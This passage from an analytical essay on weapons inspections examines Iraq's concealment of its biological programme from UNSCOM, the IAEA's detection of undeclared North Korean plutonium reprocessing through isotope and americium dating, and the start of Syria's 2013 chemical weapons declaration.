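Iraq denied for four years that it had had an offensive biological weapons programme. At first it admitted only to defensive research by ten scientists. According to Tucker, UNSCOM noticed senior officials and technical staff but hardly any middle managers, and inferred that Iraq was hiding many of the people who had run the work. UNSCOM eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

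The most telling evidence came from growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Western suppliers told UNSCOM that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of it in 1988 alone, but UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. Iraq said the other 17 tons had gone to four regional clinics for medical tests, and that all four clinics had burned down in riots after the war.

This story did not fit the facts. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such material a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them roughly eighty years. Hospitals normally buy it in packages of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The types Iraq bought were suitable for growing anthrax but were not the ones hospitals use most.

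Inspectors had doubts about a desert factory called Al Hakam as well. Iraq said that it made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. But its drying equipment could produce particles too fine to settle on crops and about the right size to inhale deep into the lungs. Some inspectors still doubted that it was a weapons plant because it lacked the safety measures they expected at one. Iraq later admitted making thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin there with little protection for its workers.

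UNSCOM told the Security Council of its concerns in December 1994 and reported further suspicions in April 1995. In May, Saddam Hussein and his advisers discussed how to respond, and a recording of the meeting survives. Aziz favoured admitting to a past biological programme because the gap in Iraq's account was making it hard for France and Russia to argue for lifting sanctions. Kamel warned against admitting that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. He wanted to "close" the question of 17 tons without doing so. Pauly describes these as biological agents, but Kamel probably meant the missing growth medium.

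In July 1995, Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme. It still claimed that it had never filled any weapons and had destroyed all the agents before the Gulf War.

### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

On 7 August 1995, Kamel fled to Jordan, where he spoke to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. By then, inspectors had strong evidence that Iraq had produced biological agents on a large scale, and Iraq had admitted that the programme was offensive. Kamel told them that Iraq had also loaded biological agents into missile warheads. He described a crash programme, begun after the invasion of Kuwait, to build a nuclear bomb, and a network in Europe for buying equipment illegally.

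Iraq released far more material than Kamel could have remembered. Its leaders did not know what he would reveal, so they ordered a list of everything he knew, noting which parts inspectors had already been told. Mahdi Obeidi, the scientist who had run Iraq's programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges, later recalled that officials gathered hidden documents, computer disks and equipment from several programmes. They drove them in boxes to a chicken farm that Kamel owned and locked them in a henhouse. On 18 August, an Iraqi security officer hinted to inspectors that they should look there.

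Tucker puts the haul at about 40 tons of documents, films and hardware. Iraq also made new admissions about its biological weapons, VX, missile engines and experiments with radiological weapons. In an official letter, it acknowledged that it had run an organised effort to hide banned items and documents. Officials tried to blame the whole effort on Kamel, but one of the papers from the farm, the Al Atheer document, referred to orders from a committee.

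Some later accounts give the defection too much credit. Dick Cheney, the US vice president, cited it as a reminder that defectors often reveal more than inspections do. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq's remaining nuclear secrets and most of its biological programme came to light only after Kamel left. That is fair for the filled weapons, but inspectors' detective work had already forced Iraq's admission in July. Tucker suggests that being caught in obvious lies may have caused tensions within the regime that contributed to the defection, although Coe and Vaynman attribute it to a family dispute.

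UNSCOM concluded that important papers were missing from the farm and that Iraq was probably still hiding them. The CIA's 2004 review, drawing on captured documents and interviews, judged that the handover was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment operations had ended in 1995. Inspectors could not have known this that autumn. In November they learned that Iraq had secretly tried to buy banned missile guidance equipment abroad and had not mentioned it in its August disclosures.

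### From searching for weapons to investigating concealment

UNSCOM now believed that senior Iraqis had run a concealment system for four years without inspectors detecting it. If so, inspecting suspected sites one by one would not be enough, since the same people could move the material again. In March 1996, UNSCOM began to investigate the system itself by asking who had given the orders, which units had moved the material and where they kept their records.

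UNSCOM had evidence that the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, especially the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, had moved and guarded hidden equipment in 1991. Their convoys could pass through Iraq's checkpoints without leaving any paperwork.

Confrontations soon followed. In March 1996, Iraqi officials kept a team out of a ministry building in Baghdad for 18 hours. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, acknowledged that someone had probably destroyed any incriminating documents in the building before the team got in. In June, Iraq declared five military bases in and around Baghdad off limits, citing national security. Tucker notes that Iraq had often delayed inspections before but had never refused them outright. Iraq gave way after talks between Aziz and Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman.

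The investigation produced admissions of past deception. Iraq acknowledged that officials had approved false statements to inspectors, according to an October 1996 UN report quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. That month Iraq also admitted that it had hidden missile production tools in July 1991, and said that it had destroyed them in March 1992. UNSCOM found circumstantial evidence that the concealment system still existed, but did not find the weapons it thought the system was protecting.

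In March 1997, a special team visited 17 sites, most of which belonged to the Special Republican Guard or to intelligence and security agencies. Iraq expelled American inspectors that November. In February 1998, the Security Council endorsed special procedures for visiting presidential sites, but by then the dispute was also about sanctions. Saddam Hussein had told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". If the sanctions would stay either way, he had little reason to put up with the inspectors.

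Iraq announced in August 1998 that it would stop cooperating and broke off relations with UNSCOM at the end of October. It relented in mid-November after American and British threats, then reversed itself again. On 16 December, Butler withdrew his inspectors, shortly before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. According to UNMOVIC, he did so after Iraq had made their work impossible. Some accounts, including Pauly's, say instead that Iraq threw the inspectors out.

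### The return of inspectors and the search after the invasion

Saddam Hussein did not let UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, into Iraq until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, later recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people for interviews. UNMOVIC found missiles that exceeded the range limit by about 30 kilometres and began having them destroyed. But Iraq had few new weapons to give up and little proof of what it had done in 1991. The invasion began in March 2003.

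The United States then formed the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. According to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, an American general first led the group, and David Kay, a former weapons inspector, joined in June 2003 to direct the search. The group's 2004 report is usually called the Duelfer report, after UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, who had taken over from Kay.

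The Duelfer report found that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. As Coe and Vaynman summarise it, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The Foreign Service Journal makes the more cautious claim that Iraq had no militarily significant chemical or biological stocks in April 2003, but did have a limited number of banned missiles. American forces later recovered several thousand chemical munitions from the 1980s, which were dangerous to handle but fell far short of the active arsenal that the American and British governments had described.

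### Why would a disarmed state obstruct inspectors?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for Iraq's behaviour. Braut-Hegghammer argues that it was trapped by its earlier lies and too disorganised to correct them. Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist whose evidence Coe and Vaynman use, thinks Saddam Hussein was protecting the people and places that kept him alive. According to the theory of deterrence by doubt, he wanted Iran, Israel or enemies at home to believe he might still have the weapons. Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq as a case of the transparency-security trade-off.

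Deterrence by doubt became a popular explanation after the invasion because it neatly resolved the puzzle. A weak ruler might prefer that his neighbours overestimate him. The bluff may also have seemed low-risk to Saddam. *The CIA misread Saddam*, an October 2004 report in The Vindicator, noted that he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If so, he could have hoped to fool Iran without fooling Washington.

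However, Pauly found no new evidence for the theory in the Iraqi records. At a recorded meeting in late 1998, Saddam Hussein worried that his own colleagues might think he was hiding weapons, and assured them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Recordings cannot rule out the theory, since a leader who was bluffing might hide it even from his ministers. But Iraq handed over documents in 1995 and later tried to help Blix's inspectors, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping everyone unsure whether it had weapons.

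Braut-Hegghammer calls Iraq's situation a cheater's dilemma. Each new admission proved that Iraq had lied before and so made other states less likely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. At the May 1995 meeting, ministers argued over how much they could confess without making things worse, which closely fits this description. The reaction to Iraq's further disclosures after Kamel's defection also supports it. The CIA noted that they deepened suspicion because they included weapons that the UN had not known about. Jafar said that "one cover-up led to another" and that the policy kept backfiring on officials, in a passage from a history of the nuclear inspections that Milan quotes in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*.

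The second part of her argument concerns disorder inside the regime. Subordinates did not reliably carry out orders, and Iraq's leaders did not always know what their own organisations had done. Kamel told the May meeting that some of the teams doing nuclear work were "not known to anyone", and after he fled, officials had to work out which secrets he could give away. In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a seminar based on Iraqi and UN sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) found that the regime was still struggling to make subordinates cooperate in 2002 and 2003, despite the growing threat of war. New confessions at that stage would also have strengthened the case for an invasion.

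Pauly accepts much of this but thinks it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. In his view, Iraq also held back because its leaders came to believe that the punishment would continue whatever they did. He calls this an assurance dilemma, in which a threat works only if the target believes that complying will end the punishment. American officials gave Iraq good reason to doubt that it would. In 1997, Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made it US policy to seek the overthrow of Saddam Hussein. Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002.

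Neither account fully explains Iraq's behaviour before 1996, because Iraq was committing new violations as well as hiding old ones. In 1993 and 1994 it secretly flight-tested a banned missile and tried to copy the gyroscopes that guide Scuds, using some of the staff and buildings that UNSCOM was monitoring. It did this while seeking an end to sanctions, so at least part of the regime was still willing to take new risks to keep its missile programme going.

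Koblentz's explanation is most convincing for the later disputes. During the 1990s, the United States covertly helped Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had placed people on inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search, and the Special Security Organization was responsible for both hiding weapons and protecting him. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary, almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and recordings show his officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime.

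If the organisation that guarded Saddam Hussein also held the secret files, we would expect obstruction at its offices whether he feared for his safety or was hiding weapons. The recordings, and the absence of weapons after 2003, make fear the more likely explanation. But Koblentz's argument is mainly about the late 1990s, and it does not explain why Iraq lied in its first declaration or why soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were following trucks full of nuclear equipment.

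Coe and Vaynman build on Koblentz to explain why the United States and Iraq never made a deal that would have left both better off. They argue that the United States needed very intrusive inspections because Iraq was strongly tempted to cheat and had a record of hiding things well, but such inspections would have exposed the security arrangements that kept Saddam Hussein alive. Without that danger, they claim, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and there would have been no war.

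This claim is too strong. It is plausible for 1997, but before 1995 Iraq had weapons work to hide, and inspections that did not endanger Saddam Hussein would still have exposed it. Pauly's evidence raises another problem, since a deal also required the United States to lift sanctions in return for disarmament, and by the late 1990s it was saying it would not. Coe and Vaynman could reply that American leaders wanted a new government in Baghdad largely because they could never be sure the old one had disarmed. It is hard to tell whether better proof would have changed their minds. In the spring of 2002, months before inspectors returned, President George W. Bush was telling people he had decided to remove Saddam Hussein.

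The explanations conflict less if each is applied to the years it fits best. Until 1995, Iraq was mostly hiding past programmes, and some current missile work, from people it thought would punish any admission. After that, fear of spies and coups better explains why it blocked visits. Disorder and distrust help explain its conduct throughout the period.

### How past lies and blocked visits misled other governments

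Iraq's early concealment made its later truthful statements very hard to believe. Its 2002 statement that it had no banned stockpiles was broadly right, but inspectors had disproved similar claims it made in 1991, 1992 and July 1995. According to Time magazine's summary of the CIA's later explanation of its error, the agency believed Saddam Hussein was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before.

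Kamel's defection in particular convinced analysts that Iraq was an expert deceiver and would reveal a programme only after someone had caught it lying. After that, finding nothing did not reassure them. Coe and Vaynman note that American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, because they expected a country so skilled at concealment to leave little evidence.

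The formula for a clean report, given earlier, shows how much this belief can matter. Suppose Iraq would accept inspection whether or not it had disarmed, and an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that it has. If the outsider thinks inspectors have a 50% chance of finding hidden weapons, a clean report should raise the estimate that Iraq has disarmed to 33%. If the outsider thinks they have only a 5% chance, the same report should raise it to just 21%. People who gave Kamel all the credit for exposing the biological programme were likely to underrate the inspectors, and so to learn too little when inspectors found nothing.

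Senior American officials also treated obstruction as proof of weapons. Some intelligence analysts pointed out at the time that Iraq might be protecting the regime's security, but this had little influence. The officials' error was to consider only whether an armed Iraq would block inspectors, when the strength of the evidence depends just as much on whether a disarmed Iraq would do the same. Suppose that an armed Iraq would block nine in ten visits to a palace, and that a disarmed Iraq afraid of a coup would block eight in ten. Someone who began with even odds should put the chance that Iraq was armed at 53% after a blocked visit. If that person wrongly believed that a disarmed Iraq would block only one visit in ten, the estimate would be 90%.

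Iraqis misread the inspectors in much the same way. After the invasion, a former American inspector questioned captured scientists about gaps in the old material balance. They were surprised that he wanted to know, because they had assumed the questions were always a pretext.

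## North Korea, 1992 to 1994: open declared sites and closed undeclared ones

In May 1992, two months after Iraq admitted that it had kept banned weapons, IAEA inspectors began work in North Korea. Unlike Iraq, North Korea had not lost a war, and it let the inspectors in under an ordinary safeguards agreement, which sets out how the IAEA checks a state's nuclear material. It opened its main nuclear plants and let the inspectors take samples, which soon suggested that it had extracted more plutonium, a material for nuclear bombs, than it had declared. The inspectors then asked to examine two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

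### The 1992 declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 December 1985. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), an extract from Fischer's history of the agency, mentions widespread reports that the Soviet Union had insisted on this before it would supply nuclear power stations. The power stations never arrived. New members have eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea set political conditions, and its agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, more than six years after it joined.

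On 4 May, North Korea sent the IAEA its declaration, called the initial report. Until then the agency had officially known only about a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test assembly. North Korea listed a working 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, a fuel factory, two much larger reactors under construction, and a building it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

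The laboratory, 180 metres long and six storeys high, was really a reprocessing plant. A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel to extract the plutonium. North Korea said it had run the plant only once, in the spring of 1990, using damaged fuel rods from the 5-megawatt reactor. It declared about 100 grams of plutonium from that run. David Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, notes that this is too little for even a crude bomb. North Korea also said its scientists had separated a few grams in an experiment in 1975.

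Hans Blix, who led the IAEA before he led UNMOVIC, toured the plants that May. Afterward, North Korea invited IAEA officials to visit any site in the country, including sites not in the initial report.

### Why the plutonium and the waste should have matched

Plutonium has several isotopes, forms of the element with different atomic weights. Fuel in a reactor first produces plutonium-239. Heavier isotopes, such as plutonium-240 and plutonium-241, build up the longer the fuel stays there. The proportions of the isotopes therefore show roughly how long and how intensely the reactor irradiated the fuel.

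Reprocessing separates plutonium from other elements but leaves these proportions unchanged. It never recovers all the plutonium, so some ends up in the liquid waste and on the equipment. If North Korea had run only one campaign, the plutonium it showed inspectors and the traces in the waste should have had the same mix of isotopes.

The share of plutonium-240 in the waste, and in traces on the equipment, differed from the share in the declared plutonium. In a briefing to the Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published, Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that don't match. There should therefore have been other plutonium that matched the waste, and other waste that matched the declared plutonium. Compute accounting similarly looks for a mismatch between an AI developer's computing capacity and the uses it declares.

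The IAEA also calculated that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea claimed. More heavily irradiated fuel contains more plutonium, so the calculation suggested that North Korea had declared too little.

### How inspectors dated the plutonium

Inspectors wiped the insides of the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled newly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Europe and the United States then analysed the wipes using methods that could detect a few femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of plutonium.

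To date a sample, the laboratories measured its americium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Newly purified plutonium contains almost no americium, so the amount that has built up shows how long ago someone purified it. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, and t is the time in years since purification, then:

R = e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.3 ≈ 0.0485 per year

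Solving for the age gives t = ln(1 + R) / λ. Americium-241 decays too slowly to affect the result much over a few years. The table shows the ratios this formula predicts for samples analysed in 1992.

| Year of separation | Age in 1992 | Americium-241 per atom of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1 year | 0.05 |
| 1990 | 2 years | 0.10 |
| 1989 | 3 years | 0.16 |
| 1975 | 17 years | 1.28 |

According to Albright, the IAEA's measurements fitted separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. A single campaign should have given roughly the same date for every sample. Albright's account of the method uses an older value for the half-life, 13.2 years, but that changes a three-year age by only about three months.

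North Korean workers cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which could in theory have removed more of one element than the other and so distorted the dates. The IAEA therefore took samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and found the same kind of inconsistency.

### Grams or kilograms?

The samples showed that the declaration was probably wrong, but not by how much, because a wipe can reveal that a reprocessing campaign took place without revealing how much fuel went through the plant. Blix told the Security Council that the analysis could not distinguish between grams and kilograms of undeclared plutonium.

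IAEA inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed extra fuel from its small research reactor, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams of plutonium, or it might have secretly removed fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms.

The larger estimates depended on American intelligence that the 5-megawatt reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989. Albright calculated that this was long enough to remove at least half of its 50 tonnes of fuel. Judging by the isotopes in the IAEA's samples, each tonne would have contained just under 0.3 kilograms of plutonium, so half to all of the fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kilograms. If the plant recovered 90% of that, North Korea would have had 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

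No outsider saw North Korea remove this fuel. The shutdown gave it an opportunity to do so, and the samples make undeclared reprocessing likely, but the figure of 6 to 13 kilograms depends on the assumption that North Korea removed the fuel then and reprocessed all of it. Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, notes that the US State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the "one, possibly two" bombs estimate in 1993. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* records that American officials said in late 2001 and 2002 that North Korea already had one or two weapons. By January 2003 the CIA was again saying only that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for them.

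### The two suspected waste sites

The inspectors' best hope of learning more was to look for the missing waste. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Ten kilograms would leave 2,000 cubic metres, enough to fill most of an Olympic swimming pool.

In September 1992, North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit two undeclared sites at Yongbyon. The officials concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other was a building under military control about 150 metres from the reprocessing plant. Their hosts said it had one storey, and the officials saw some military equipment inside but nothing nuclear.

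The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of the same building under construction. They showed a lower storey, which North Korea had since hidden by piling earth around it. They also showed trenches, possibly for pipes, running towards the reprocessing plant. The visitors had not known to look for a basement and had brought no equipment that could find one.

The images also showed an outdoor site with the round and square openings typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors. The site closely resembled one near Baghdad that the IAEA knew well. North Korea had covered its own site with earth, removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs on top. North Korea had shown inspectors a different waste store nearby, which was new and hardly used.

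Accounts differ on when North Korea hid the outdoor site. Blix said it did so in the autumn of 1992, after inspectors had begun asking about the inconsistencies, so North Korea may have been reacting to the sample results. An American official told Albright that North Korea had camouflaged both sites shortly before inspections began, which would mean it had planned in advance what inspectors would see.

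### The special inspection request

The IAEA first tried to get access to the two sites without a confrontation. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, Blix asked to visit them under North Korea's invitation to see any place in the country. The North Korean minister of atomic energy did not refuse, but he said that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal". North Korea refused in January, saying that both sites were military and that the IAEA had relied on another country's intelligence.

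On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two sites. The agency had never before requested one at an undeclared site. Its Board of Governors met in closed session to look at the satellite images, and on 25 February it endorsed the request without a vote.

North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors because the United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a large annual military exercise, and North Korea was in a state of "semi-war". Two days later it gave the three months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal.

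The board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May, the council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. China and Pakistan abstained. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was to take effect.

### North Korea's answers and the IAEA's replies

North Korea maintained that its declaration was true. It made four main arguments in letters that appear in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) and in a memorandum of January 1995, which its UN ambassador circulated to the treaty's members (Pak (1995), in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*).

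North Korea said that the IAEA had estimated the plutonium's composition and quantity from average figures for the reactor's fuel, when it should have calculated separately for the damaged rods. It claimed that inspectors had accepted in February 1993 that they might have made a mistake, and had agreed to recalculate. Blix demanded a special inspection the day after the inspectors returned to Vienna.

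The technical point is reasonable, because fuel near the centre of a reactor receives several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how the reactor had run could explain a few of the inconsistencies. But North Korea provided few operating records to support this, and an error about irradiation would not explain why the glove boxes contained plutonium of three different ages. The complaint about timing is weaker, since the two sides had been discussing the inconsistencies for months and in early January the IAEA had raised the possibility of a special inspection.

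**Waste from the 1975 experiment.** North Korea said its scientists had poured solution from the 1975 experiment into the waste tank, so the tank contained plutonium from two sources. It said it had told Blix this in May 1992.

This could explain why the waste did not match the declared plutonium, but not the traces in the glove boxes, which Albright describes as the hardest inconsistencies to explain away. It also does not explain the dates. By 1992, plutonium from 1975 would have had more than ten times as much americium, relative to its plutonium-241, as plutonium from 1990. Mixing a little of the 1975 plutonium into a sample from 1990 could have made the sample look older, but could not have made it look as if it came from 1991.

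North Korea said that the two places were conventional military sites protecting the nuclear centre, and that the IAEA had no right to inspect them. It pointed out that IAEA officials had already visited one and seen that it was military. It also argued that if it opened one site, the United States would demand another, until all its bases were exposed.

The IAEA replied that a site was not exempt from inspection just because it was military or someone had put military equipment there. Blix said the agency was interested only in the space under the building's floor. He also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples.

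North Korea accused the IAEA of partiality, saying that its officials were helping the United States to spy on the country. It called the satellite images forgeries and said that the IAEA's board had earlier rejected the use of such intelligence. It also complained that the agency ignored its demand for inspections of American nuclear weapons in South Korea. According to an IAEA report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), North Korea demanded at talks in September 1993 that the agency apologise, cancel its resolutions and hold the responsible staff to account, and would not discuss anything else first.

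The IAEA denied that it was biased. It said its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. This is a good answer to the charge that the United States had invented the dispute, because the samples would cast doubt on the declaration even if the images were fake.

Concealment is the most likely explanation for North Korea's refusal, although the country also had some reason to fear spying. It regarded the United States as an enemy, and the images had come from American satellites. Even an honest government might refuse to let foreigners into a military building in the middle of a nuclear complex. But the IAEA had offered to limit what its inspectors would see, and North Korea would not discuss the offer or suggest another way to test for waste. Earth and trees also covered the outdoor site. This evidence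 does not show how much plutonium North Korea was hiding.

### Why did North Korea let inspectors in?

No recordings like those from Iraq show what North Korea's leaders were thinking, so any account of their motives is inferred from their actions and the public statements they made to justify themselves.

North Korea may have joined the treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union promised it power stations. That promise does not explain why North Korea accepted inspectors in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved without delivering the power stations.

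In its withdrawal statement, North Korea said it had accepted inspections on the understanding that there would be no American nuclear weapons in Korea and no nuclear threats against it. Before inspections started, the United States had announced that it was withdrawing its short-range nuclear weapons and had suspended the Team Spirit exercise. North Korea stopped receiving inspectors when the exercise resumed in March 1993, as one would expect if the suspension had been part of the bargain. But the IAEA's board had demanded a special inspection less than two weeks earlier, so it's hard to tell which mattered more.

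North Korea may also have thought that declaring its 5-megawatt reactor and its reprocessing plant would tell Washington little that was new. American intelligence had known about the reactor since the 1980s, and newspapers had reported a suspected reprocessing plant at Yongbyon in 1989. Admitting to one small reprocessing campaign would also have given an innocent explanation for any plutonium that inspectors found in the plant. Hussein Kamel had likewise wanted Iraq's nuclear declaration to cover only what was already known.

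If North Korea was hiding plutonium, it probably did not know how much the samples could reveal. The IAEA's particle analysis came from methods that scientists developed for use in Iraq after the Gulf War. The IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992) records that the agency's board had already approved the text of North Korea's safeguards agreement in September 1991. North Korea's earlier experience of the agency came from inspections of its research reactor, which began in 1977.

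The behaviour of the plant's staff fits this explanation. When inspectors asked for samples of highly radioactive waste, North Korean technicians had to improvise a way to reach it, and officials said some received excessive doses of radiation. If the North Korean government had known what the samples would show, it would probably have found a reason to refuse.

North Korea may have hidden its waste sites because it knew that a large waste store would give it away, without knowing that a few specks of dust could do the same. It may therefore have badly underestimated the detection probability in the model above, even though it hid the things that inspectors could see.

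An honest government would also have helped the inspectors take samples, so the case against North Korea rests on the sample results and on what it did afterwards. Its early cooperation counts slightly in its favour.

### How the reactor's history was lost

After June 1993, North Korea claimed a "unique status", partly inside and partly outside the treaty. It let inspectors service the cameras and seals at its declared plants but refused many other checks. By December, Blix was reporting that these visits no longer gave any meaningful assurance, even about the declared plants. When inspectors returned to the reprocessing plant in March 1994, they found broken seals and, to their surprise, a nearly complete second production line. Samples and radiation measurements did not indicate that the plant had recently reprocessed fuel.

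The IAEA still had one way to check North Korea's account without visiting the waste sites. North Korea said that, apart from the damaged rods, the fuel in the 5-megawatt reactor was the original load from 1986. If it had secretly replaced the fuel in 1989, the rods would have had only five years of irradiation instead of eight. The IAEA wanted to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions as North Korea unloaded the reactor, and measure them later. It needed to know the positions because irradiation varies greatly across the reactor.

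In May 1994, North Korea began unloading the fuel without these arrangements. It worked around the clock with a new machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and removed almost all the fuel in about five weeks. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods in the storage pond, but once the rods were there, nobody could ever establish where each one had been in the reactor. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), North Korea rejected three alternatives, and the agency found no technical or safety reason for the rejections.

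North Korea replied that inspectors and cameras had watched the work and that its own method left it possible to measure the rods. Inspectors could confirm that nobody had taken the unloaded fuel away, but they could no longer use it to find out what had happened in 1989.

### The 1994 freeze

The United States began to seek sanctions in June, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped restart negotiations. On 21 October 1994, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its 5-megawatt reactor, its reprocessing plant and related facilities, and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water power reactors, worth about $4 billion, and supply fuel oil until they were ready. Light-water reactors are less suited to making plutonium for weapons.

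The agreement postponed the dispute over the 1992 declaration. North Korea did not have to let the IAEA verify the declaration until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before the delivery of key nuclear components. Fischer reports that people took this to mean a delay of at least five to seven years. In a book that Lewis quotes, the American negotiators explained that the president and his advisers thought it more urgent to prevent further plutonium production than to find out how much North Korea had already made.

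The treaty allowed North Korea to reprocess plutonium as long as it declared the plutonium and let the IAEA inspect it, so the freeze went further than the treaty required. Critics were therefore only partly right that the United States was rewarding North Korea for giving up something it should never have done. But North Korea did receive a large offer of aid while keeping inspectors out of the suspected waste sites. If other governments concluded that being caught might lead to a bargain instead of a punishment, inspections would have deterred them less.

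The freeze was easy to check because IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously until 2002 and could see whether the reactor and the reprocessing plant were running. But they had no authority to look elsewhere, apart from one unfinished reactor at Taechon (Carlson, *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, 2020). The Agreed Framework had no specific provisions on undeclared plants. It collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. That December, North Korea cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered its inspectors to leave (IAEA, *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2002).

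### An unanswered question

By then the IAEA and North Korea had held 17 rounds of technical talks without resolving any of the main issues. Blix (1996) reported that the two sides had made no progress even on preserving the information needed to check the declaration. In 2000, the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the declaration, and North Korea would not discuss a plan for doing so.

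In 2008, North Korea gave the United States thousands of pages of records from Yongbyon and again denied that it had separated any significant amount of plutonium before 2003. Albright, who had earlier set out the evidence against the 1992 declaration, said the records were consistent with North Korea's account and would have been extremely difficult to forge. Lewis therefore took seriously the possibility that the declaration was accurate. The records strengthen North Korea's case on the quantity, but they do not explain the dates from the glove boxes. An undeclared campaign that produced only grams of plutonium might fit both the records and the dates.

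Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another freeze, but it covered the same five facilities as the first. North Korea ended all cooperation with them in April 2009, by which time it had tested a nuclear weapon. In April 2026, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, estimated that North Korea had a few dozen warheads, according to The Washington Times (2026). Grossi also reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled a uranium enrichment plant, but Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms* notes that the agency had to judge the building's capacity from the outside.

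## Syria, 2013 to 2026: a treaty joined with an incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 because it feared American air strikes. On 21 August that year, in the third year of Syria's civil war, an attack with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) attributes the attack to President Bashar al-Assad's forces and puts the number of dead at more than 1,400.

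The United States threatened air strikes after the Ghouta attack. To avoid them, Assad's government agreed, under American and Russian pressure, to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria joined on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. UN investigators had not yet published their findings on Ghouta. Their report is dated 16 September in The Trench's list of official documents, *Chemical weapon disarmament in Syria*. On 27 September, the Security Council made the American and Russian plan binding. Syria had to declare its whole stockpile and let other countries help destroy it.

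As in the model of acceptance under threat, a government that meant to keep some of its weapons had almost as much reason to join the treaty as one that meant to give them all up.

### What Syria declared and gave up

By late October 2013, Syria had given the OPCW inventories of the munitions, chemical agents and precursors (the agents' ingredients) at its storage sites. It had also supplied plans of the sites, diagrams of how some of its production plants worked, and information on binary weapons, which keep two chemicals apart until shortly before use. The declaration was a third larger than outsiders had assumed, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*.

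A declaration may exceed expectations because outsiders had underestimated the programme, rather than because the state is being candid. If so, those outsiders are also poorly placed to notice what is missing.

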